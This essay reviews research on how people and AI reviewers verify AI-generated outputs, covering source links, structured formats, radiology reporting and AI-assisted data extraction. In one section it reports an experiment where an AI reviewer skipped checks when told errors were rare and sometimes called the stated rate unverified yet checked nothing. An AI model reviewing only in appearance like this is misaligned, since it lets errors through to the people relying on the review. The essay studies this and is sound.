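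The assumption about costs is more doubtful, because a missed error often harms someone other than the reviewer. If a reviewer counts a missed error as a loss of 60 minutes when the real loss is 600, q† for that reviewer is 5/50, or 10%. At an error rate of 10%, this reviewer would check nothing, even knowing the rate exactly. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) use a similar model to show that handing work to an AI can benefit a rational worker and harm the employer, and that a tiny difference in the ability to detect errors can switch a worker from verifying to not verifying. A fast, careless review therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer trusts the AI too much, because the reviewer may have little to lose from a missed error.

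Real reviewers can also look directly at an error and fail to report it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage scans. Making the targets rarer has raised the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%. The search model also predicts that people will miss a larger share of rare errors, because they stop searching sooner. Caruso and colleagues, however, attribute the effect mainly to people wanting stronger evidence before they report a target they seldom see. Rules that make errors rarer could make reviewers more reluctant to report them in the same way, and more wrong records would then get through than the model predicts. In several recent experiments, though, the effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right, so reviewers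 who never hear about missed errors may be less affected.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the prediction about over-trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked briefs containing nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for each of three companies. It could use a tool to look up one line of a company's quarterly filing at a time, so the number of lookups measured its effort. Lijo planted a single wrong figure in some of the briefs, such as a number from the wrong quarter. In the prompt, Lijo told the reviewer that a lookup takes 3 minutes and a missed error loses 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

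In the main comparison, the reviewer checked the same 40 briefs with prompts that gave different error rates. The true rate was 30%. When the prompt gave that rate, the reviewer looked something up for every brief and missed no errors. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per brief, made none for 29 briefs, and missed an error in 22.5% of the 40. By the prompt's time values, this saved about 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes later. Making fewer lookups would have saved time overall only if each missed error lost less than about 95 minutes, but the prompt counted 600 minutes for each.

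The AI reviewer missed more errors only because it looked up fewer lines. In all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated 3% error rate as unverified hardly helped. The reviewer still missed an error in 17.5% of the briefs, and in 26 of 40 reviews it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

Other results fit the search model less well. In a separate set of 120 reviews where the prompt gave the true error rate, the average number of lookups rose with the error rate, but 96% of the reviews included either no lookups or all nine, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. Partial checks were still useful, since a single lookup caught 32% of planted errors and three caught 48%.

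The experiment tested one AI reviewer, not people, and gave it explicit prices in its prompt. All the errors it missed were planted, because the AI that drafted the briefs made none of its own in 140 attempts. The result supports the claim that over-trust makes a review faster and worse. But Lijo did not vary the form of the brief, so the result does not show whether a schema causes over-trust. Lijo also did not test the more hopeful prediction that easier checking reduces both total time and missed errors.

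### Do people weigh the cost of checking?

People seem to adjust their searches to costs, at least in simple inspection tasks. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) ran two experiments on whether inspectors stop searching when they should according to such models. Ten participants looked for faults on printed circuit boards while the share of faulty boards and the costs varied. According to Kee, the results supported the models.

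Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied the same trade-off with AI advice. Across five studies, they measured over-reliance among 731 online participants who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. In some conditions it also showed its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

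Highlighting the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares), where checking the suggestion without it took the most work. The second study is closer to the question about schemas because it gave people the same path in two forms. One group saw the path drawn on the maze, and the other read it as a list of steps ("left, up, right" and so on). People accepted more wrong suggestions with the list than with the drawn path, and the list was no better than showing no path.

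In an exploratory study, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In the search model, drawing the path lowers κ and the bonus raises c, and both should reduce missed errors.

However, mazes make wrong suggestions easy to detect. Anyone who followed the path of a wrong suggestion was certain to reach a wall, whereas a source link can lead to a real sentence that contains the wrong number. The stakes were also low, and the studies report over-reliance rather than time saved.

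*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. The paper lists 29 results from earlier studies and compares people who had AI advice with people alone and the AI alone. People with AI advice did better than both in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. In 21 of the other 24 cases they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but the AI's answer and confidence score worked just as well without the explanation. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already published when they did so. The pattern is therefore better read as a hypothesis that fits existing results than as an independent test.

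Two examples of highlighted text illustrate the point. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise isn't enough to confirm that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The trial record has fields of both kinds. A link to the sentence that gives the number randomised is enough to check that number, but a link to one sentence may not be enough to classify the primary outcome if another part of the report defines it differently.

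Fok and Weld also describe a maze in which the task is to find the *nearest* of three exits. They expect that showing the path to one exit would help little, because the person would still have to work out the other two paths, but that showing all three would help. Similarly, if a report gives the numbers randomised and analysed on different pages, a link to the number analysed shows only that this number appears in the report. Links to both numbers would let the reviewer see which one belongs in the field.

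One experiment comes close to distinguishing the effect of easier checking from that of over-trust. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge AI-extracted answers in five fields, such as a study's location and main finding. The answers came from three popular articles about conserving threatened animals, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had only the full article, a second had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation of the answer written by a language model.

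People checked answers faster with either the retrieved paragraphs or the explanations than with the full article. Those given paragraphs were about as accurate as those given the full article, but those given explanations trusted the answers more and caught fewer errors. The search model predicts this difference if paragraphs lower κ and explanations mainly raise m. The explanations were biased toward supporting the answers because the prompt told the language model to justify each one, although it sometimes pointed out that an answer was wrong instead. Irons and colleagues still recommend the full article for more complex answers, where a few paragraphs may leave out something important. All three groups judged answers in the same fixed fields, so the experiment does not show how the structure itself affects checking.

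## Do people find errors faster when the same answer is given more structure?

There is little evidence that structure alone helps people find errors. Testing this requires changing an answer's form while keeping its content the same. The experiments closest to this design suggest that links to the source save time, and that people catch more errors when an interface divides a solution into steps and adds other aids.

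### Linking a summary to its data

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method for writing text about data such as basketball statistics. Instead of writing a name or number from the data directly, the model writes a reference to the field that holds it, such as `visitor.city`. Software then replaces each reference with the field's value, such as "Portland", so the reader sees ordinary prose. Hovering over a value shows the name of its field and highlights the matching cell in the table. A reference can also include a calculation, such as adding the scores from the first two quarters to get the half-time score.

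Because software copies the values, the model cannot mistype them, but it can still choose the wrong field or write something false around a correct number. Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 games and found more than 99.5% of them right for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding links afterwards by matching equal values worked much worse (35% and 46% right), because a game has about 640 fields and many hold the same number.

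To test whether the links help people check, the researchers took five correct summaries and made three wrong versions of each by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by at most 2. Sixty online participants each compared four summaries with the table, two with links and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, and participants earned a bonus for correct verdicts.

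With links, people took 1.98 minutes per summary instead of 2.50, about 20% less, and were equally likely to identify errors. The second result is less certain because people judged only about 60 wrong summaries in each form. If they caught three-quarters of the errors, for example, a true difference of 10 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The links should have made the planted errors easier to find, because the researchers had swapped the reference itself, so the label showed the wrong field. In one practice example, the summary gave Stephen Curry 38 points when he had scored 37, and the label on "38" identified it as his team's three-point shooting percentage. Anyone who read the label could spot the mistake without searching the table.

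In Lijo's model, making errors easier to find should reduce both checking time and missed errors. Participants may instead have checked the numbers one by one, with or without links. If so, links would shorten each comparison, but the number of missed errors would depend on how carefully people compared the numbers.

The result applies most directly to reports that a model writes from a database. The trial team instead goes from prose to fields, so its source has no named fields to link to. A similar label would still help. If the reviewer could see "number analysed" beside the value 398 in `total_randomised`, the error would be obvious.

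### More confidence without more accuracy

Links also made SymGen's participants more confident in their verdicts. Their average confidence rating rose from 4.44 to 4.63 on a five-point scale, which the paper reports as a 5% increase. They found checking easier too, rating it 4.14 with links and 3.63 without, where 5 is easiest.

These ratings measure people's confidence in their own verdicts, not their trust in the AI. The links may have corrected underconfidence, if people without them were less sure than their accuracy justified, or worsened overconfidence, if those people were already too sure. The study doesn't settle which is true, because a five-point rating can't be compared directly with a percentage of correct verdicts.

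Extra confidence could matter in practice if, for example, reviewers pass records they are unsure about to a colleague. If links make reviewers more confident but no more accurate, they will pass on fewer records, and the colleague will have fewer chances to catch their mistakes.

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) found nearly the opposite pattern. The study linked phrases in AI-written summaries of medical notes to the matching passages in the notes. Twenty participants answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, with links for half of the questions. They got 70% right with links and 12.5% without, and took 1.8 minutes on average with links and 2.9 without. Their confidence did not clearly differ with and without links.

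Accuracy rose sharply in one study with no clear change in confidence, while in the other reviewers became more confident but were no more or less accurate. A team will therefore learn little about whether a new format helps its reviewers by asking how sure they feel.

Differences between the tasks may explain why links improved accuracy in only one of the studies. SymGen's participants knew they were looking for errors and had to consult the table with or without links. The readers of medical notes had to answer a question, and the summary seemed to answer it, so without links they had less reason to check whether the note contradicted it. Kambhamettu and colleagues also made the questions deliberately tricky, which probably increased the effect of the links.

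Their links were less reliable than SymGen's. Of 159 that experts examined, 129 were completely correct and 12 were wrong, mostly because the summary itself contained an error. Experts took 10 to 25 minutes to validate and correct a summary and its links for a note of about 300 words. If an organisation needs links of that quality, this work could cancel out the minute each later reader saves.

Neither study changed the structure of the answer. Participants read the same kind of prose in both conditions, and only the links differed.

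### Worked solutions in four forms

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, did vary the structure. They asked 125 undergraduates to check AI-written solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom floor, given the number of 6-inch tiles along each side. Each student saw solutions in only one of four forms:

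- plain text
- text divided into highlighted steps
- pseudo-code, with one line for each calculation
- a graph, with quantities as boxes and operations as the lines between them

A language model first tagged the facts, steps and calculations in each solution. A model then used a fixed template to turn the tagged solution into each form, so that the content would stay the same.

The wrong solutions came from a dataset in which each solution has one labelled wrong step. The nine types of error include miscalculations, missing steps, invented facts and faulty unit conversions. In the bathroom problem, a faulty conversion might turn 60 inches into 6 feet. Every student judged ten solutions, one with each type of error and one with no error. A student who called a solution wrong also had to identify the faulty step.

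| Form | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three structured forms reliably beat plain text on verdicts and on locating the wrong step, but their verdict scores did not differ reliably from one another. No two forms, plain text included, differed reliably in time. The 7-second gap between text and graph is small beside the standard deviation of about 40 seconds within each group. The study therefore supports a gain in accuracy but not in speed, while SymGen's links improved only speed.

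Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, for locating the step and for time. Three different measures are unlikely to produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The separately reported comparisons between pairs of forms are a safer guide.

### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

A student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. The verdicts therefore mainly measure how readily people reject a solution. Each student saw only one correct solution, so each form had only about 31 chances for a false alarm, too few to show whether the graph caused more false alarms.

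False alarms matter much more in ordinary work than in this experiment. Suppose a new form raises the share of errors caught by 12 points and the false alarm rate by 5 points. In this experiment, each student would catch about one more error, and only one student in twenty would raise an extra false alarm. A reviewer checking 400 fields, 20 of them wrong, would catch 2.4 more errors but reject 19 more correct values.

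The results for naming the faulty step answer part of this objection. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would be right 14% to 25% of the time. Suspicion alone can't explain why accuracy rose from 66.1% to 85.2%, so the students who saw the graph must have followed the reasoning better.

But the percentages themselves will not apply to a set in which 5% of values are wrong, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The researchers accepted the imbalance because a balanced set covering all nine types of error would have needed 18 solutions per student, and they feared that tired students would check less carefully.

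Unlike most reviewers, the students also had no source to consult beyond a short problem, which they could have solved themselves. A reviewer can't use reasoning alone to work out, for example, how many people a trial randomised.

### Structure, or the aids that came with it?

Besides their structure, the structured forms had several aids that the plain-text version lacked. They placed the problem beside the solution, so students did not need to scroll back to it. They also summarised the problem's key numbers, gave each quantity its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the steps. The idea for the colours came from *HoT* (2025), which highlights the facts behind an answer.

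The version with highlighted steps still explained the solution in sentences, but it accounts for 7.1 points of the 12.1-point difference between plain text and the graph. The remaining 5 points could be due to chance. Most of the measured benefit therefore came without replacing prose with another notation. It may have come from the aids, from dividing the text into steps, or from both. Most students rated the aids as neutral or helpful, but those ratings do not show which aids helped them find the errors.

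Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, isolated text structure more cleanly. They took answers from three small models and had a language model rewrite each justification as numbered steps, leaving the final answer unchanged. Their score measures how well a rater can tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the justification. It averages the rater's accuracy over four equally weighted groups, formed by dividing right and wrong answers according to whether a rater had judged them correctly without the justification. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, and a perfect rater scores 1.

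On GSM8K, the problem set Zhou and colleagues also used, numbered steps lowered the score for all three models, by 0.017 to 0.047. On harder mathematics and two sets of factual questions, the changes ranged from −0.014 to +0.037, with no consistent direction.

Adding information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out disagreements. This raised the score in every case, by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, a stronger model marked the claims it judged false, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. Source links also add information the bare answer lacks, so these results are consistent with the benefits seen with SymGen and the medical notes.

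However, the raters in this test were language models. Zhu and colleagues compared the models' ratings with those of 19 students on 40 mathematics problems and found moderate agreement, but the students rated the original justifications, not the numbered versions. A language model reads a list as a sequence of tokens, so it gains nothing from a layout that makes the right line easier to spot. If numbered steps help people mainly by making lines easier to spot, this test would not detect the benefit.

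The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. More text may add little for people who can already check an answer themselves.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested a similar change with people. They showed marketing and sales staff explanations of AI-written data analyses and asked them to list the flaws. Ten people read the explanations as paragraphs. In a second survey, 18 others read explanations divided into steps, and half of these explanations also listed alternatives to each step.

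People noticed only one flaw much more often in the steps than in the paragraphs. The AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the paragraphs, and eight of nine noticed it in the steps. With groups that small, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The second survey also used new AI answers, so the format was not the only thing that changed.

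When Virk and Liu added alternatives to the steps, only four of nine people noticed the same flaw. But on four of the eight tasks, people found the most flaws when they saw alternatives. Extra information can evidently distract as well as help. In the survey with paragraphs, people flagged explicit mistakes more often than omissions. For instance, no one named a variable that the AI should have added to its sales data. The trial record has the same kind of omission because it leaves out the early stopping.

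In another small experiment, people worked faster with a graph but were about as accurate without it. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merged several models' reasoning into a graph that shows how many attempts support each step. Eighteen participants had to find the central step behind the majority's answer and the point where two answers diverge. They were right 82% of the time with the graph, 82% with vote tallies and 79% with transcripts of a debate between models. The median time per question was 3.4 minutes with the graph, 5.1 with the tallies and 4.4 with the transcripts.

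The three versions did not contain the same material, though. The graph showed only the best-supported reasoning for each of the two answers, so part of the time saved may come from this selection rather than from the layout. Participants were also looking for important steps, which were not necessarily errors.

### Bare fields against prose

These experiments don't test the simplest comparison, in which people check the same AI output for errors both as a paragraph and as bare JSON or a table. No recent preprint appears to report an experiment that does.

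*Reading Between the Curly Braces* (He, Cutler and McNutt, 2026) comes closest to testing bare JSON. The study assigned each of 215 online participants one of seven data formats, including JSON, YAML (which uses indentation in place of braces) and XML (which wraps every value in tags). Participants answered questions about a table of school grades or a software settings file, such as which quiz Alice did best on. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, time or perceived difficulty. People did better with some formats than with XML when adding new fields, but not when only reading.

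Each combination of format and file had only 15 to 17 participants, enough to detect a moderate effect but not a small one. The result suggests that teams don't need to worry much about which structured format their reviewers read, but it doesn't show how any of these formats compares with prose. Looking up Alice's best quiz is also easier than noticing that one of her grades is wrong, because the question tells the reader where to look.

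A study of privacy policies offers a more distant comparison, since it involved neither AI output nor a search for errors. In *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026), readers' accuracy on comprehension questions was 2.5 points higher with a "nutrition label", a standardised summary, than with a version that unfolds as the reader scrolls.

A direct test could show reviewers the same values from the trial records either in sentences or in named fields, with source links in half of each. Comparing the four versions would separate the effect of structure from the effect of links, and show whether links help more in one form than the other. The records would need to contain a model's own mistakes at their usual rate.

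Such a test would need many records. Suppose that reviewers miss 30% of the errors in prose and 20% in fields. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 wrong values in each format, even if every verdict were independent of the others. If 5% of the values were wrong, reviewers would have to check about 5,800 in each format. Planting errors in half or nine-tenths of the outputs makes a study feasible, but reviewers then expect errors far more often than they would at work.

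## In professional work, does the time saved come from the form or from the AI?

Forms save radiologists time mainly by sparing them from writing prose. When people extract data from papers or patient records, most of the saving seems to come from the AI, which finds the facts. Neither result shows that people check an AI's answer faster because it is in fixed fields. Only one of the studies below timed the review of the same material in both prose and a form, and people, not an AI, wrote the drafts.

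Researchers in radiology have measured the effects of the form and the AI separately. Radiologists traditionally describe an image in their own words, but many hospitals also have forms with a field for each possible finding, and an AI can fill in the same form in advance. The AI in these studies is an image classifier, not a language model, so the results have no bearing on constrained decoding. But the radiologist's task is close to the trial team's, because both compare a set of fields with a source and correct them.

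### One set of X-rays, three kinds of report

In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), two medical students and six trainee radiologists each reported on the same 35 chest X-rays in three sessions at least two weeks apart. In the first session, they typed reports in their own words, with keyboard shortcuts for common phrases. In the second, they filled in a form, grading eight items, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the left lung, on a five-step scale from absent to severe. In the third, the form already contained an AI's grades, which they could keep or change.

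The researchers compared each report with the majority vote of six expert radiologists, using Cohen's kappa (unrelated to the κ in Lijo's search model). Their version is

kappa = 1 − D/E,

where D is the average squared difference between the reader's grades and the experts', and E is the average that would result from pairing the two sets of grades at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because of the squares, calling a severe finding absent, which is four steps out, counts 16 times as much as an error of one step.

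| | Free text | Empty form | AI-prefilled form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per X-ray, all readers | 88 | 37 | 25 |
| Seconds, four least experienced readers | 114 | 51 | 31 |
| Seconds, four more experienced readers | 62 | 24 | 19 |
| Agreement with experts (kappa), all readers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The form alone saved 51 seconds per X-ray and the AI saved another 12, so the form accounted for about four-fifths of the time saved. The more experienced readers saved only 5 seconds when the AI prefilled the form, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.125). The empty form made no clear difference to accuracy, but the AI's suggestions raised agreement for both groups of readers and brought the novices to the same level as the more experienced readers (0.71).

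The prefilled form was faster and more accurate than the empty one, so a hospital choosing between them would not need to calculate a break-even defect cost. The 51-second saving is harder to apply to reviewing AI outputs.

### What the form saved

Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the image and the report box for a total of 42 seconds per X-ray with free text and 22.5 seconds with the empty form. That difference explains only about 20 of the 51 seconds saved. The other 31 seconds came from time when their eyes were on neither, probably mostly on the keyboard, although the tracker also lost some data.

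Most of the saving therefore seems to be typing time. A person who checks an AI's draft does not have to type the report, whether it is in prose or in fields, so most of this saving would disappear.

With the form, readers also concentrated on the parts of the chest that the eight items covered and paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs. The hospital's usual form has space for other findings, such as a collapsed lung or a bone problem, but the experimental form did not. The scoring covered only the eight items, so overlooking a collapsed lung did not lower a reader's score. Similarly, no field in the trial record prompts anyone to notice that the trial stopped early.

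Practice may have contributed too, because everyone used the formats in the same order and saw the same images each time. People get faster at this kind of work. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a system in which people correct records that an AI has extracted from papers. Averaged over four projects, the time to check a paper fell over the first 20 papers. SCILIRE also reuses corrected records as examples for the AI, so its users got better drafts as well as more practice.

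Khoobi and colleagues reply that times fell abruptly when readers started using the form, and that accuracy should have improved between the first two sessions if readers remembered the images, but did not. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain the drop from 88 seconds to 37. It could more easily explain part of the 12-second saving credited to the AI, which readers used last.

### An AI that did better than the people it helped

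The AI alone agreed with the experts more closely than the readers it assisted did. The paper gives the AI's kappa as 0.81 in the results and 0.86 in the methods, where it cites an earlier validation, and does not explain the difference. Both figures are well above the assisted readers' 0.71, so the readers must have replaced many good suggestions with worse ones of their own.

Khoobi and colleagues told the readers that the AI was a work in progress and could make mistakes, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it. Their trust was too low, although other studies of image reading have found the opposite problem, automation bias. The AI may also have had an advantage in matching the experts' grades, because it had learned from about 122,000 X-rays with reports from the same hospital.

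The kind of evidence probably mattered too. A reader who doubts the number 412 can check it against the sentence that contains it, but one who doubts that an opacity is "moderate" can only look at the image again and form another opinion. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. An X-ray allows little of that verification, so these readers had no reliable way to tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones.

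### A form that saved nothing

Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues (2024), in *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results*, also timed chest X-ray reports in the three formats but found a different pattern. Three trainee radiologists each wrote 20 reports in free text, 20 in an empty form and 20 in a prefilled form. Each started with a different format, which controls for practice better than a fixed order, and none of them saw the same X-ray twice. The reports took 85.8 seconds in free text, 85.6 in the empty form and 66.8 in the prefilled form.

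With all three formats, the trainees saw a second copy of the X-ray on which a commercial AI program had marked its findings. With free text or the empty form, they had to enter those findings themselves. With the prefilled form, software had already entered them, and the trainees confirmed, changed or rejected each one. The 19 seconds saved (22%) therefore came from not having to copy the AI's findings by hand. This figure does not measure how much the AI helped them read the image.

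Here a fixed form does help, though it speeds up data entry rather than judgement. Software can put a finding in the right place in the report only if both the AI's output and the report have defined fields. Jorg and colleagues point out that some commercial tools produce prose instead, which radiologists have to transfer to the official report manually.

The empty form did improve the reports in one respect. Two senior radiologists rated completeness at 3.2 out of 5 for free text and 4.4 for the empty form, and gave almost the same scores for correctness. Prefilling the form changed neither rating significantly. The raters could presumably recognise each format from its layout, so the scores may partly reflect a preference for forms. The scores are also for whole reports, so they do not show how many of the AI's false findings the trainees accepted.

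### Why the studies disagree

Free-text reports took almost the same time in the two studies (88 and 86 seconds), so the disagreement comes from the forms. Khoobi and colleagues' form took 37 seconds to fill in, while the other study's took 86, most likely because it required more work. Khoobi and colleagues used eight items already set to "none" or "normal", and most of the findings on their X-rays were mild, so many fields probably needed no change. In the other study, the AI marked 294 findings on 60 X-rays, about five on each, and the trainees had to look at the marked copy and enter the findings one by one.

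How people write free text also matters, because a form has less time to save if they dictate and speaking is faster than typing. Many radiologists dictate, but Khoobi and colleagues had their readers type. They contrast their results with a small pilot study by Harris and colleagues, in which radiologists dictated their free-text reports on five brain scans and the structured format was slower.

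Research on radiology reporting uses the word "structured" in two ways. *Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021) reviewed 63 studies published up to August 2020. In 44 of them, structure meant a layout that organises the radiologist's prose, such as a template with headings or a checklist. In the other 19, it meant choosing the content from menus or by clicking through a decision tree, which replaces much of the prose.

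The effects on time were therefore mixed. According to the review by Nobel and colleagues, Hanna and colleagues found that seven templates reduced dictation time but had no consistent effect on total reporting time. Hawkins and colleagues found that prefilled templates changed neither dictation time nor the error rate, while Kim and colleagues found that menus shortened the reporting of bone density scans. The only experiment in the review's top class of evidence tested a click-through system for reporting brain scans of patients with a possible stroke. The system made reports neither more accurate nor more complete. Nobel and colleagues consider the evidence for structured reporting weak overall.

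A form seems to save time when it is short, most of its fields can stay at their default, and the alternative is typing. These conditions have little to do with checking someone else's answer.

### Checking another person's report

One radiology study did time the checking. In teaching hospitals, a trainee usually drafts the report, and a senior radiologist compares it with the images and corrects it. The senior radiologist's role is like that of the trial team's reviewer, except that a trainee writes the draft instead of an AI.

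*Impact of Structured Reporting of Lower Extremity CT Angiography on Report Quality* (Melzig, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) studied scans of the leg arteries, which take far longer to report than chest X-rays. Four trainees produced two reports for each of 40 scans, one in ordinary prose and one in a detailed click-through form that also allowed some free text. Two senior radiologists then divided the reports so that each saw every scan once, in one of the two formats.

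| Average minutes per report | Prose | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee writes the report | 25.9 | 30.4 |
| Senior radiologist checks and corrects it | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Total | 36.4 | 36.6 |

The senior radiologists took 42% less time with the form, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The trainees took 4.5 minutes longer with it, but this was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published spreads puts their extra time between zero and about nine minutes. The overall difference is also uncertain by about five minutes in either direction, so the study doesn't establish that the form neither saves nor adds time overall.

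Opinions in the department were divided the same way. Senior radiologists gave a median answer of 5 out of 5 when asked whether the form was an improvement, while trainees gave 3.5. The most common complaint was that creating a report took extra effort. Still, the share of these reports written with the form rose from 52% in the first quarter after its introduction to 66% in the fourth, although the department actively encouraged its use only for the first four weeks.

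If the trainee has to spend extra minutes on the form to make the check faster, an AI could save those minutes by filling in the fields itself. The faster check is the most encouraging result for constrained outputs in these radiology studies, but it has at least three possible explanations, and only one of them would clearly apply to an AI's output.

The form may have made the reports easier to check by putting each artery in a fixed place. If so, an AI's fields should have the same advantage. Or the form may have led the trainees to write better reports, leaving less to correct. The two senior radiologists gave the forms median ratings of 8.0 and 9.5 out of 10 for factual accuracy, and both rated the prose reports 7.0. A checklist can remind a trainee to look at an artery, but it may not do the same for a model. For example, enforcing a schema did not make Ray's small models more accurate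 overall.

The third possibility is that the tidy reports only looked more accurate. The same people checked and rated the reports, and they could see which format they had. If the form made them trust the reports too much, they would have checked less and finished sooner, as over-trusting reviewers do in Lijo's model. An independent audit of the corrected reports would distinguish this from a real improvement, but the study timed the checks without counting the remaining errors.

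### Extracting data from papers

Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, depend on the kind of work the trial team does. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data within six reviews that were already under way. In one arm, people extracted the data in the traditional way, while in the other a version of Anthropic's Claude extracted it and a person checked the result. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies, and the adjudicators did not know which arm each answer had come from.

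The AI-assisted arm got 91.0% of items right and the human arm 89.0%, a difference of about three items in a study of about 148. Major errors affected 2.5% of items in the AI-assisted arm and 2.7% in the human arm. The assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers had trouble recording time consistently.

The accuracy gain is less certain than it looks. The published confidence intervals (90.4% to 91.6% and 88.3% to 89.6%) match a formula that treats all 9,341 items as independent. Items from the same paper tend to be easy or hard together, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The adjudicators also used discretion in judging the answers. The two methods agreed on only 77.2% of items, but their accuracies imply that both were right on at least 80%, so the adjudicators evidently accepted two different answers as correct for some items.

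Most errors in both arms were omissions. The AI-assisted arm was right 99.2% of the time when it gave a value, but it found only 89.4% of the values it should have. The human-only arm was right 98.9% of the time and found 86.5%. Reviewers may be better at checking a value they can see than at noticing a missing one. But the human-only arm omitted more, so the AI's draft does not appear to have made omissions worse. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, compared both arms with an "enhanced" human extraction, which could itself contain omissions.

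In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with LEADS, a small model they had trained specifically on medical reviews. Two medical researchers each worked through 90 trial reports, extracting four kinds of information from each. For half of these 360 tasks, they could see the model's answers. Those answers reduced the average time from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds (27%) and raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85. The participants timed themselves, and with only two of them, one person's habits could strongly affect the averages.

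The model's answers seem to have saved time by reducing how much participants had to search. Participants reported that the answers needed verification but helped them find the relevant place in the paper, and that without the answers they spent much of their time reading the whole text. The saving was smallest for basic study characteristics, which are often in the abstract, and much larger for trial results, which are usually deeper in the paper.

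LEADS by itself got 66% of study characteristics and 57% of trial results right in samples that annotators checked by hand. People using it achieved 85%. The samples differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the participants must have corrected many of its errors. Khoobi and colleagues' readers, in contrast, did worse than their AI. The difference fits the earlier point about evidence, because someone using LEADS can compare a doubtful number with the paper it came from.

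*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which five experienced reviewers in Japan each processed four papers about mpox, some with a summary from OpenAI's o3 and some without. The average time was 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without. After adjusting for the reviewer and the paper, the difference was 7.9 minutes, or about 23%, but the confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower with the summary to 17.3 minutes faster. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 minutes.

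A specialist judged all 20 forms accurate, but this is weak evidence that errors are rare. If one in ten AI-assisted forms contained an error, nine in a row would still be error-free 39% of the time. Some of the time saved may have come from translation. The participants were Japanese speakers reading English papers, and the AI's summary was in Japanese, although the other group could use translation software. The AI received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, less than half of a typical one. In both conditions, participants wrote their own assessments and proposed clinical actions, which limited how much time the summary could save.

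### Extracting data from patient records

The largest savings come from patient records, where the facts are scattered over several or even hundreds of documents. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* (Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared manual work with Microsoft Copilot on the records of 26 patients who had received radiation for arthritis. Collecting pain and improvement scores at fixed points in the treatment took about 30 minutes per patient by hand and about two with Copilot.

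Very little of those two minutes was review. The researchers describe the checking as light and put it at a few seconds per patient, for notes averaging about 3,500 words. The 30 minutes went into a careful reference set, for which two people worked independently and then resolved their differences. The comparison is therefore between careful human work and AI answers that were checked only briefly.

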